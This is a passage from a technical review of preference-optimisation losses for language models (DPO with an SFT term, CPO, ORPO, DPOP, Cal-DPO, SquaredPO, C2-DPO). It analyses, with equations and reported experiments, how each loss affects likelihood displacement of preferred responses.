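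The average reward rises steadily under KTO, without the initial dip of the two-gradient example. The dip may have been too small to see in an average, because at $\beta=0.1$ a drop of 2.7 nats in log-probability lowers the reward by only 0.27. The example also represents a pair with unfavourable gradients, which the other pairs in a large dataset can outweigh. For the same reason, the curve does not rule out displacement in the pairs with the most similar responses.

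In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) attribute likelihood displacement to the limitations of offline data, meaning data collected before training. But the three Eurus runs used the same offline data, and the preferred rewards fell in only one of them, so the data alone cannot be the cause. The survey also presents KTO as a special case of a general loss on the margin. KTO's loss, like DPO's, would then stay the same if the rewards of the good and bad responses fell by the same amount, but the survey's formula for KTO has separate terms for good and bad responses.

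Chen and colleagues also found that the preferred responses became less likely under DPO and more likely under NCA. They used different models, but their evidence is not fully independent, because Yuan and Cui, the Eurus paper's lead authors, are among the co-authors and the pairs again came from UltraInteract. For a Mistral-7B model, the average score over eight reasoning tests rose from 24.5 after SFT to 25.5 with DPO and 35.7 with NCA. For the larger Mixtral-8×7B, it fell from 56.3 to 50.1 with DPO and rose to 57.9 with NCA.

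NCA's advantage disappeared on general chat. Chen and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback with two rated responses per prompt, comparing NCA with InfoNCA, their generalisation of DPO to numerical ratings. InfoNCA scored 73.8 on MT-Bench and 90.7 on AlpacaEval, two tests of instruction-following, while NCA scored 73.2 and 89.9. The preferred responses lost probability under InfoNCA, as they do under DPO, but the drop did not make the answers worse in this comparison.

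## DPOP, CPO, ORPO and Cal-DPO: adding a term that supports the preferred response

Some methods keep DPO's comparison between the two responses and add a term that raises the preferred response's probability, which is a smaller change than KTO or NCA makes. DPO with an SFT term, CPO and ORPO apply this term throughout training. DPOP applies it only while the preferred response's probability is below its reference value, and Cal-DPO pulls each response towards its own target. All these terms work against displacement, but none rules it out.

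### What an SFT term does to a pair

The simplest addition is the loss from supervised fine-tuning, with a coefficient $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

Razin and colleagues prove what this does for a single pair and very small steps. The preferred response's log-probability changes at the rate it would have without the term, plus $\lambda\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, which is never negative. The same calculation gives the effect on the rejected response. With $s$ for the slope of the DPO loss, the rates are

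$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{preferred:}\quad & s\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big)+\lambda\lVert g_w\rVert^2\\
\text{rejected:}\quad & s\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)+\lambda\,g_w\cdot g_l\\
\text{margin:}\quad & s\lVert g_w-g_l\rVert^2+\lambda\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

In the two-gradient example, where $\lVert g_w\rVert^2=1$, $\lVert g_l\rVert^2=4$ and $g_w\cdot g_l=1.6$, the initial slope is 0.05 for $\beta=0.1$. The table shows the initial rates for several coefficients.

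| λ | Preferred | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.03 | −0.12 | +0.09 |
| 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.09 | +0.08 |
| 0.05 | +0.02 | −0.04 | +0.06 |
| 0.10 | +0.07 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| 0.20 | +0.17 | +0.20 | −0.03 |

The preferred response's probability stops falling once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.03. Above 0.075 the rejected response gains probability as well, and above 0.15 it gains faster than the preferred one, so the margin shrinks. Only coefficients between 0.03 and 0.075 raise the preferred response and lower the rejected one, as most people expect of preference training.

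The side effect on the rejected response also occurs beyond this example. DPO lowers the preferred response when $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, and in exactly those pairs the SFT term raises the rejected response faster than the preferred one. The SFT term therefore always pushes the margin down in the pairs where the preferred response most needs its support.

The coefficient needed to stop the fall shrinks during training, because the slope of the DPO loss shrinks as the margin grows and the slope of the SFT term does not. At a margin of 20, a coefficient of about 0.007 is enough. A small coefficient can therefore allow a temporary fall. With $\lambda=0.01$ and constant gradients, the log-probability of the preferred response in the example falls by about 2.5 nats by a margin of 16, then starts to recover. Under plain DPO, it would have fallen by 5.4 nats at that margin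 and would still be falling.

### How much fall the loss allows

Unlike plain DPO, a loss with an SFT term also puts a limit on displacement. If the reference is the starting model, the DPO part of the loss starts at 0.693 and cannot drop below zero. So if the total loss has gone down, the SFT part, weighted by $\lambda$, cannot have risen by more than 0.693, and the mean log-probability of the preferred responses cannot have fallen by more than $0.693/\lambda$ nats. That is about 14 nats at $\lambda=0.05$ and 69 at $\lambda=0.01$.

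However, no finite $\lambda$ guarantees that the mean log-probability of the preferred responses won't fall. Suppose SFT on these responses has fully converged before preference training begins, so that no small change to the parameters can raise the mean. The DPO term then moves the parameters away from this peak, and the mean can only fall or stay level. A larger $\lambda$ only makes the fall smaller. Few developers train SFT to full convergence, but the closer they come, the less the SFT term can raise the preferred responses' log-probability.

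Razin and colleagues' result also leaves out interactions between preference pairs, and the SFT terms can add to these interactions. If the preferred answer is "Yes" for one prompt and "No" for a similar one, each SFT term works against the other.

### A pessimistic derivation of the same loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues derive the SFT term differently in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024). Finite data leave the reward of many responses uncertain, so a model can learn to produce responses whose estimated reward is misleadingly high. They therefore take a pessimistic approach and judge each model by the reward function that makes it look worst compared with a baseline, considering only reward functions that fit the preference data reasonably well.

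The SFT term follows from the link between rewards and probabilities in the derivation of DPO. Take a reward $r$ and the best model for it, $\pi_r$. The model's expected reward minus its KL penalty is $\beta\log Z(x)$. The baseline's expected reward is the average of $\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$ over the baseline's responses. Subtracting one from the other cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves

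$$-\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\text{baseline}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

If the baseline's responses are the preferred responses in the data, this is an SFT term apart from a constant. Its coefficient is $\lambda=\eta\beta$, where $\eta$ sets the weight of the pessimism relative to fitting the data. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\eta=0.5$, $\lambda$ is 0.05.

The resulting method is called RPO (regularised preference optimisation). In its derivation, the term not only keeps one log-probability up but also discourages the degenerate optima of DPO, which put their probability on responses outside the data. The data are consistent with a high reward for those responses, but such models score poorly under a pessimistic choice of reward.

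### The SFT term on maths problems

Pang and colleagues ran the best-known test of the term. They used Llama-2-70B-Chat to generate 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems, and paired solutions that reached the correct answer with ones that did not. This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs, almost all on-policy. They trained on the same pairs with and without the term, at $\beta=0.1$.

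| Training | Started from Llama-2-70B-Chat | Started after SFT on the preferred solutions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61.8% | 60.3% |
| DPO with SFT term | 73.1% | 73.1% |

For comparison, the untrained model solved 55.6% of the test problems, and SFT on the preferred solutions alone raised this to 65.2%. The log-probability of the preferred solutions fell during DPO, especially when training started from the SFT model. With the added term, it rose whether training started from the untrained model or the SFT model. SFT beforehand did not help DPO, so the benefit must come from having the term active during preference training. Three more rounds, each using new solutions from the latest model, raised accuracy to 81.6%.

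The researchers chose a coefficient of 1 after trying values from 0.25 to 2. They divide the SFT term by the length of the response but leave the DPO term undivided, so this coefficient can't be compared directly with the thresholds in the two-gradient example. For a solution of 100 tokens, it corresponds to $\lambda=0.01$, which would allow an initial fall in that example. The average rose anyway, which suggests that most of their pairs had less unfavourable gradients, or that any early dip was too small to notice.

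SFT alone never trained on the rejected solutions, but it also raised their likelihood, almost as much as that of the preferred ones. The rates above imply this for a very large coefficient when the gradients point in similar directions. The combined loss raised the likelihood of the preferred solutions and lowered that of the rejected ones.

The other two tasks in the paper weaken the link between displacement and accuracy. Under plain DPO, the log-probabilities of preferred responses rose slightly on both ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. DPO left accuracy on MATH at 12.4%, against 12.5% before training, while one round with the SFT term reached 17.7%. On ARC-Challenge, DPO reached 82.8% and one round with the SFT term reached 84.8%. Preventing a fall in log-probability therefore cannot be the whole reason the term helps.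 Another plausible reason is that it directly teaches the model correct solutions, since SFT alone reached 16.8% on MATH.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains the term's benefit by suggesting that the preferred response may be very different from what the model would write, so raising its probability teaches the model little. This does not fit the GSM8K experiment, where the model itself had written nearly all the preferred solutions and DPO lowered their probability. Pang and colleagues, by contrast, consider it unclear whether the term is necessary when the responses come from other models. They also leave open how it would perform on general instructions that have no single best answer. In the safety experiment by Razin and colleagues, an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals but raised refusal rates less than filtering the data did.

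The guide also lists a setting in TRL, an open-source training library, that combines DPO and an SFT loss with weights of 1 each. Such weights are hard to interpret without knowing whether the program sums or averages the SFT loss over the tokens.

### A flat preferred reward in a 2026 study

The evidence from Pang and colleagues comes from a 2023 model. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a much newer and smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, with an SFT coefficient of 0.5 and $\beta=0.5$. Both parts of the loss used log-probabilities averaged over tokens. Training adjusted only small add-on matrices (LoRA) in 8 of the model's 32 layers, and Yuan repeated it with eight random seeds.

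Most of the 549 training pairs contrasted a detailed answer about a company's financial filings with a shortened version without the numbers and dates. The others contrasted a call to the right software tool with a call to a wrong one.

By the end of training, the likelihood of the preferred responses had hardly changed. At least 96% of the margin came from lowering the likelihood of the rejected responses. The exact change for the preferred responses depends on the model's numerical precision. Yuan trained the model with its weights compressed to 4 bits, and also measured the change with the original, uncompressed weights.

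| Mean log-ratio per token | 4-bit model | Uncompressed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred, when the scaled margin first reached 3 | −0.072 | −0.173 |
| Preferred, end of training | +0.052 | −0.028 |
| Rejected, end of training | −14.2 | −5.9 |

Values this close to zero can still add up over a whole response. At 0.028 nats per token, a 200-token response loses 5.6 nats in total, and at the low point it would have lost about 35. Whether the run ended in displacement therefore depends on which version of the model one measures. Yuan reads the curve as consistent with an SFT term that reduces the fall without fully preventing it.

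The low point is hard to explain by considering each pair separately. When the scaled margin reached 3, the slope of the preference part had shrunk to about 0.024, roughly a twentieth of the SFT coefficient. In the two-gradient example, the preferred response's probability would have been rising strongly long before then. Interactions between pairs or the finite size of the steps may be responsible, but Razin and colleagues' result covers neither.

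The study has no run without the SFT term, so it cannot show that the term kept the likelihood of the preferred responses steady. The likelihood might have stayed steady anyway, because the two responses in each pair were easy to tell apart and the model had already been through SFT on similar material.

The term also directly affects only the responses in the training pairs. Yuan tested the model on three tasks with a fixed answer format and measured its accuracy and the log-probability of the correct answers.

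| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct answer, change in nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting fields from a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| Writing a tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Choosing one of five category labels | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

The preference data contained no examples of choosing a label, and accuracy on that task fell by 30 points. A developer who looked only at the preferred reward would have seen almost no change. Without a comparison run, we can't tell whether the preference part, the SFT part or both caused the drop.

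### CPO: an SFT term without a reference model

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues designed CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) for machine translation. According to *InPars+* (2025), CPO addresses two weaknesses of SFT: human translations limit how good the model can become, and SFT cannot teach the model to reject the errors in those translations. Each source sentence in the training data has three translations, one by a human, one by a stronger model such as GPT-4 and one by the model being trained. An automatic quality score determines which translation is preferred and which is rejected.

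CPO replaces DPO's reference model with a uniform distribution, which drops out of the comparison, and adds an SFT term:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CPO}}=-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)+\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\Big]$$

CPO drops the reference model, which saves the memory and computation a second model requires. As with SimPO, this does not change the direction in which the comparison pushes a pair. Razin and colleagues' result for DPO with an SFT term also applies to CPO, so the upward push is again $\lambda\lVert g_w\rVert^2$.

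If $\lambda$ is 1 and the SFT term uses summed log-probabilities, that push dominates. In the two-gradient example, both responses become more likely and the margin shrinks, so training resembles SFT with a weak preference signal. Averaging the term over 40 tokens would reduce the effective coefficient to 0.025, slightly too small to stop the initial fall.

### ORPO: a preference term inside ordinary fine-tuning

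ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in *ORPO* (2024), starts with ordinary SFT rather than a preference loss and adds a term against the rejected response, so developers can skip the separate preference stage. The term is needed because SFT on preferred responses also raises the probability of rejected ones. Pang and colleagues saw this effect too, and note that the ORPO paper had already reported it.

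The loss, as *RainbowPO* (2024) states it, is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ORPO}}=-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\left[\log p_w+\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\Big)\right]$$

Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are per-token probabilities, computed as the exponential of each response's average log-probability per token. The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds, so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3. Like CPO, ORPO has no reference model. Its $\lambda$ multiplies the comparison term, not the SFT term, so a small $\lambda$ means strong support for the preferred response.

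Hong, Lee and Thorne chose odds because a ratio of probabilities would suppress the rejected response too strongly in a model that has not yet adapted to the task. If $p_w$ is 0.6 and $p_l$ is 0.3, the probability ratio is 2, but the odds ratio is 1.5/0.43, or 3.5. For the probability ratio to reach 3.5 with $p_w$ still at 0.6, training would have to push $p_l$ down to 0.17. The odds ratio therefore reaches a given value with a smaller gap between the two probabilities.

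In the gradient of this loss, the comparison term pushes the preferred response up with a per-token weight of $\lambda k/(1-p_w)$ and the rejected one down with a per-token weight of $\lambda k/(1-p_l)$, where $k$ is one minus the value of the sigmoid. The SFT term adds 1 to the per-token weight on the preferred response.

For the running example, with log-probabilities of −50 and −52 over 40 tokens each, $p_w$ is 0.29 and $p_l$ is 0.27. At $\lambda=0.1$, the weight is 1.07 on the preferred response and 0.07 on the rejected response. With the gradients from the two-gradient example, the preferred response would start to lose probability only if $\lambda$ exceeded about 2.6. Below a $\lambda$ of about 1, the rejected response gains probability too, which is the more likely problem.

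A rise in the probability of the preferred responses also means less under ORPO than under DPO, because ORPO usually starts from a model that has not been through SFT, where those responses have a lower probability. An ORPO model can show no displacement and still give the preferred responses less probability than SFT alone would have given them.

### DPOP: a penalty with a switch

Pal and colleagues found that DPO can lower the preferred response when the two responses have a small edit distance, as with two solutions to a problem that differ in only a few tokens. Their loss, DPOP (DPO-Positive), adds a penalty inside the comparison:

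$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPOP}}=-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_w-\rho_l-\lambda_P\max(0,-\rho_w)]\big)\Big]$$

The penalty is zero while the preferred response is at least as likely as under the reference model. Below that level, each nat of log-probability it loses counts $1+\lambda_P$ times. Because the penalty depends on this fall and not on the edit distance between the two responses, it can also help with pairs that differ in many tokens. Edit distance failed to predict displacement in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

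For losses with unequal weights, the same researchers' analysis gives the preferred response's rate below the reference level, apart from a positive factor, as

$$(1+\lambda_P)\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l$$

In the two-gradient example this is positive if $\lambda_P$ exceeds 0.6. DPO then lowers the preferred response's log-probability when it is at or above the reference level, and the penalty raises it again once it is below. With small steps it stays close to its starting value while the rejected response's log-probability keeps falling. At $\lambda_P=0.3$ the penalty is too weak to prevent the decline, and the preferred response's log-probability falls half as fast as under DPO.

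Unlike an SFT term, the penalty sits inside the sigmoid, so its gradient fades when the pair is well separated. Suppose $\lambda_P$ is 5, the preferred response has lost 10 nats and the rejected one has lost 200. At $\beta=0.1$ the sigmoid's argument is 14, and the slope is less than a millionth of its maximum. This pair's own loss will then do almost nothing to bring the preferred response back up. The loss also doesn't limit how far the preferred response can fall, because with this $\lambda_P$ the argument stays positive whenever the rejected response loses more than six times as much.

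### Cal-DPO: a target for each response

IPO sets a target for the difference between the two log-ratios. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, set a separate target for each log-ratio and keep DPO's comparison alongside:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Cal-DPO}}=\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\left[-\log\sigma(\rho_w-\rho_l)+\Big(\rho_w-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(\rho_l+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\right]$$

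The targets come from assigning a reward of ½ to every preferred response and −½ to every rejected one, then dividing by $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$ they are +5 and −5 nats. If the data include actual scores, these can replace the fixed rewards. The change takes one line of code and needs no new coefficient.

Xiao and colleagues write that the targets ensure that the preferred response ends up more likely than under the reference model. The loss encourages this, but the preferred response can still become less likely early in training. Each response starts 5 nats from its target, so the upward and downward pushes are equally strong, as in DPO. In the two-gradient example, the preferred response's log-probability therefore falls at first. It drops only about 0.3 nats before the upward push, which grows with distance from the target, reverses the fall. It then rises to 5 nats above its reference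 value. At $\beta=0.01$ the targets are ±50 nats and the drop is about 2.7 nats.

The targets also cannot be met for responses in general. Suppose half the probability under the reference model belongs to good responses and half to bad ones. The good responses can at most double their total probability, so their log-ratio cannot exceed 0.69 on average, well below the target of 5. In this case, the exact solution of the RLHF problem has log-ratios of about +0.69 and −9.3. Cal-DPO's targets differ from these because they leave out the normalising term $Z(x)$. The model can still meet the targets on the training pairs, since these are a tiny part of all possible responses, but the log-ratios of new preferred responses of the same kind cannot rise as far on average.

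The table applies all five losses to runs A and B, with $\beta=0.1$ and 40-token responses, to show how differently a fall in the preferred response's likelihood affects each loss. The last column gives the largest fall possible while the loss stays below its starting value.

| Loss | Start | Run A | Run B | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with SFT term, λ = 0.05 | 3.19 | 3.13 | 2.13 | 14 nats |
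| CPO, λ = 1 | 50.6 | 60.1 | 40.1 | 0.6 nats |
| ORPO, λ = 0.1 | 1.32 | 1.54 | 1.04 | 2.6 nats |
| DPOP, λ_P = 5 | 0.69 | 3.05 | 0.13 | no limit |
| Cal-DPO | 50.7 | 850 | 50.0 | 2.1 nats |

A tighter limit is not necessarily better. CPO has the tightest limit because, at this setting, it mostly trains the model to imitate the preferred responses. Cal-DPO hardly rewards run B, where the preferred response has overshot its target by 5 nats and the rejected one has fallen 5 nats too far. Cal-DPO's limit also grows as $\beta$ shrinks, to about 21 nats at 0.01, and Xiao and colleagues found small values usually worked better.

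The Cal-DPO paper compared the rewards of the preferred responses under DPO and Cal-DPO for a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model trained on UltraFeedback and for Pythia-2.8B trained on TL;DR. In both cases, these rewards fell below zero under DPO and kept rising under Cal-DPO, while the rewards of the rejected responses fell under both losses. The paper also tested several of the other losses. The win rates below are against the model after SFT, as judged by GPT-4, for Pythia-2.8B trained on TL;DR and on Anthropic-HH, a set of human-judged dialogues.

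| Loss | GSM8K accuracy, Zephyr 7B | Win rate, TL;DR | Win rate, Anthropic-HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 28.1 | – | – |
| DPO | 21.8 | 71.2 | 69.3 |
| SLiC | 33.7 | 68.6 | 65.5 |
| CPO | 33.1 | 73.1 | 72.3 |
| DPOP | not reported | 73.0 | 68.8 |
| DPO with SFT term | not reported | 69.4 | 65.3 |
| Cal-DPO | 34.9 | 75.6 | 73.5 |

Xiao and colleagues attribute Cal-DPO's lead in mathematics to its control of the preferred rewards. That explanation is less certain because SLiC came within 1.2 points of Cal-DPO on GSM8K, even though the version they used is a purely margin-based loss with no term supporting the preferred response.

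Results for the SFT term are also mixed. Adding it to DPO lowered the win rate on both Pythia datasets, whereas Pang and colleagues found a large gain on GSM8K. CPO, which also contains an SFT term, beat DPO on both Pythia datasets. Xiao and colleagues suggest that CPO trails Cal-DPO because CPO's extra term acts only on the preferred response. However, they plot reward curves only for DPO and Cal-DPO, so readers cannot relate the scores for CPO, DPOP and DPO with an SFT term to changes in the preferred responses' rewards.

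## SquaredPO, chi-squared PO and DPO-Shift: changing the divergence or the weight on the rejected response

SFT terms and penalties such as DPOP's support the preferred response by adding a term to the loss. Other methods change how the comparison scores a response whose probability has moved. Chi-squared PO and SquaredPO replace the KL penalty from which DPO is derived, while DPO-Shift and Bounded DPO reduce the influence of the rejected response. C2-DPO also adds a term, but its term links the probabilities of the two responses. The C2-DPO paper also contains an early version of the theory behind SquaredPO.

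### From a penalty to a loss

The drift penalty in the RLHF objective is a KL divergence, which is one member of a family called f-divergences:

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f(t_y),\qquad t_y=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $t_y$ is the factor by which the response's probability has changed, so its logarithm is the log-ratio $\rho$. The function $f$ sets the penalty for each value of $t_y$, with $f(1)=0$. The KL divergence uses $f(t)=t\log t$.

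At the optimum of the RLHF problem, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective. The reward minus the marginal charge, $r(x,y)-\beta f'(t_y)$, is therefore the same for every response. Subtracting this quantity for the two responses in a pair gives their difference in reward, and inserting that difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss called f-DPO:

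$$\mathcal L_{f\text{-DPO}}=-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w)-\beta f'(t_l)\big)\Big]$$

For the KL divergence, $f'(t)=\log t+1$. The ones cancel and the DPO loss remains.

Wang and colleagues, who proposed f-DPO, required $f$ to be convex. Pipano and colleagues prove that convexity is unnecessary. For functions whose slope has a limit at zero, the derivation instead requires $f'(t)$ to go to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero. This guarantees that the optimal model gives every response some probability. Without it, the optimal model could give a response zero probability, and the derivation could not recover that response's reward.

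The chi-squared divergence, $f(t)=\frac12(t-1)^2$, fails this test because its slope at zero is only −1. Huang and colleagues therefore added the KL function to it to get chi-squared PO. SquaredPO uses half the squared logarithm, which is not convex.

| Loss | f(t) | f′(t), apart from a constant | f is smallest at |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | t log t | log t | 1/e ≈ 0.37 |
| Chi-squared PO | ½(t − 1)² + t log t | t + log t | 0.57 |
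| SquaredPO | ½(log t)² | (log t)/t | 1 |

### A penalty that covers only the data

The last column matters because the same losses can also be derived from a different problem, in which the penalty applies only to the responses in the dataset. Both responses in a pair are still penalised, so the derivation is unchanged and gives the same loss. DPO training may therefore be solving this second problem, which leaves responses outside the dataset unpenalised.

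In that problem, let $c$ be the factor at which $f$ is smallest, with $c$ at most 1. Pipano and colleagues assume that, for each prompt, some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as every response in it. They then prove that any optimal model satisfies

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\le c\cdot\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

for every response $y$ in the data, whether preferred or rejected. The assumption is mild, because the data leave out almost all possible responses.

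The proof is by contradiction. If an optimal model gave some response in the data more than $c$ times its reference probability, moving the excess to the best response outside the data would lower the penalty, because $f$ is smallest at $c$ and the response receiving the excess adds no penalty. The move would not lower the reward, so the model could not have been optimal.

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, had already proved this kind of result for DPO, including the derivation from the incomplete penalty. Pipano and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, extended it to other choices of $f$. They call a function displacement-resistant if its minimum lies at 1 or above. This condition is necessary for avoiding displacement in the problem with the incomplete penalty, but they have not shown it is sufficient.

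It is not sufficient for SquaredPO. At $c=1$, the inequality says that no response in the data ends above its reference probability, which leaves plenty of room below. How far a response falls depends on its shortfall, meaning the reward of the best response outside the data minus its own reward, divided by $\beta$. Setting $f'(t)$ equal to minus the shortfall gives these log-ratios at the optimum:

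| Shortfall | DPO | Chi-squared PO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | −3.0 | −2.1 | −0.9 |
| 50 | −51.0 | −50.0 | −2.9 |

Even under SquaredPO, a preferred response loses probability whenever a response outside the data has a higher reward. But the drop grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the reward shortfall, whereas under the other two losses it grows in proportion to the shortfall. The difference in $c$ between DPO and chi-squared PO amounts to less than half a nat, far less than the drops of 48 to 73 nats that Razin and colleagues measured under DPO and IPO.

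The result also covers only optimal solutions, not training dynamics. The DPO loss has other minimisers, including the full RLHF solution, so the proof does not show which solution a particular run will reach.

### How the new losses act on a pair

With its $f'$ filled in, the SquaredPO loss looks like DPO with a separate, changing $\beta$ for each response:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SquaredPO}}=-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta_w\,\rho_w-\beta_l\,\rho_l\big)\Big],\qquad \beta_i=\frac{\beta}{t_i}\ \text{ for } i=w,l$$

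A response's $\beta$ doubles if its probability halves, and becomes about 148 times as large if its log-probability falls by 5 nats. Pipano and colleagues had to stop this growth once the fall reached 50 nats to avoid numerical overflow. They attribute the loss's effect to the larger $\beta$, which they say strengthens regularisation and so counteracts the fall.

SquaredPO's gradient weights each response by $(1-\rho)\,e^{-\rho}$, apart from a factor common to both. Both weights start at 1, so SquaredPO initially moves the pair in the same direction as DPO, and in the two-gradient example the preferred response's log-probability begins to fall. The rejected response's log-probability falls faster, so its weight grows faster. The preferred response then loses up to 0.4 nats for each nat the rejected one loses, compared with 0.25 under DPO.

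The fall is still much smaller, because the growing $\beta$ lowers the loss after only a small change in the probabilities. The table shows how far the probability of the preferred response in the example has fallen by the time each loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.007, assuming constant gradients and very small steps.

| β | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16.7 nats | 1.1 nats |
| 0.01 | 167 nats | 1.8 nats |

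In this example the protection comes entirely from the updates shrinking early. SquaredPO can also pull the preferred response back up, but only if it has fallen further than the rejected one, for instance because of updates from other pairs. Suppose the preferred response has lost 5 nats and the rejected one 4. At $\beta=0.01$, the upward push on the preferred response is more than 1,700 times as strong as under DPO. If the rejected response has lost 6 nats instead, both the loss and the push are close to zero. The loss therefore doesn't limit how far both responses can fall together.

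The loss does little to raise the preferred response either. The weight $(1-\rho)\,e^{-\rho}$ reaches zero when a response has gained 1 nat and is negative beyond that. Once a preferred response is more than 2.7 times as probable as under the reference, the loss pushes it gently back down, and it pushes a rejected response that has gained that much further up. This reversal happens because the slope of $f$ starts to decrease at $t=e$.

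Chi-squared PO weights each response by $1+t$. Both weights start at 2, and the rejected response's weight drops towards 1 as its probability falls. In the two-gradient example, this makes the preferred response's probability start rising again after a loss of only 0.3 nats, whatever the value of $\beta$. The weighting only helps while the responses are near their reference probabilities. Once both have lost several nats, both weights are close to 1 and the updates are almost the same as DPO's. If $g_w\cdot g_l$ is more than twice $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, the probability of a preferred response at or below its reference level never starts to rise.

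### SquaredPO and DPO over four epochs

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs, using LoRA and $\beta=0.01$ for every loss. After each epoch, they computed the log-ratios of all 92,900 preferred responses in the training set. Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but the mean and median log-ratio fell much less than under DPO, and the most extreme falls did not occur. The difference between SquaredPO and DPO grew with further training.

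They also tracked individual responses. If a preferred response's probability dropped in the first epoch, it almost always dropped again in every later epoch under DPO, but rarely did under SquaredPO. A second experiment, with Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, showed the same pattern more weakly.

| Share of responses that fell in epoch 1 | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, fell again in epoch 2 | 99.99% | 10.91% |
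| Llama, fell in every later epoch | 99.63% | 4.21% |
| Qwen, fell again in epoch 2 | 93.72% | 25.56% |
| Qwen, fell in every later epoch | 35.57% | 1.64% |

A response leaves the count after one epoch in which its log-ratio does not fall, even if it only stays flat. The low figures for SquaredPO therefore do not mean that the other responses recovered. One would also expect flat log-ratios from a loss whose updates fade early.

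GPT-4 then compared summaries by the trained models with summaries by the original Llama model, on 512 posts from the validation set.

| Win rate against the original model | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SquaredPO | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% |
| Chi-squared PO | 51.2% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| DPO | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |

Longer training made the DPO model considerably worse but did not do the same to the SquaredPO model. However, the SquaredPO model was hardly better than the one it started from. These results could mean that SquaredPO resists over-training, or only that it changes the model very little.

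The choice of $\beta$ makes it harder to decide between the two. Pipano and colleagues took 0.01 as a standard setting for DPO and did not tune it for SquaredPO, which may have put SquaredPO at a disadvantage. But at this value DPO's updates fade so slowly that they still have more than half their initial strength at a margin of 100 nats. A DPO run with a larger $\beta$ might have shown less displacement and lasted longer, and it would have shown how much of the benefit comes from the shape of the new loss.

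After one epoch, the models were nearly equal on general tests. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 29.6% for DPO, 29.3% for chi-squared PO and 29.2% for SquaredPO. Their MT-Bench scores, in the same order, were 7.93, 7.90 and 7.92 out of 10. By then, DPO had lowered the likelihood of the preferred responses more than SquaredPO had, but it did not score visibly worse on these benchmarks.

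### C2-DPO: tying the two probabilities together

C2-DPO starts from the fact that DPO provides one equation for two unknown probabilities. The paper's first version, *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025), illustrates this with a pair whose reference probabilities are 0.02 for the preferred response and 0.01 for the rejected one. With $\beta=1$ and a target of ten to one in favour of the preferred response, the loss is minimised whenever the preferred response is 20 times as probable as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, and so do 0.001 and 0.00005. (The paper prints 0.0002 for the last number, which would give a ratio of only 5.) Compared with the reference, both responses are more probable in the first solution and less probable in the second.

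Asadi and colleagues add a second equation, which keeps a total over the two responses at its reference value:

$$\varphi\big(\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big)+\varphi\big(\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)=\varphi\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\big)+\varphi\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

If the function $\varphi$ is strictly increasing or decreasing, the probabilities of the two responses can no longer move in the same direction, so at the optimum the preferred response has gained probability and the rejected one has lost some. In the example, taking $\varphi$ as the logarithm gives about 0.063 for the preferred response and 0.003 for the rejected one, while using the probabilities directly gives 0.029 and 0.001.

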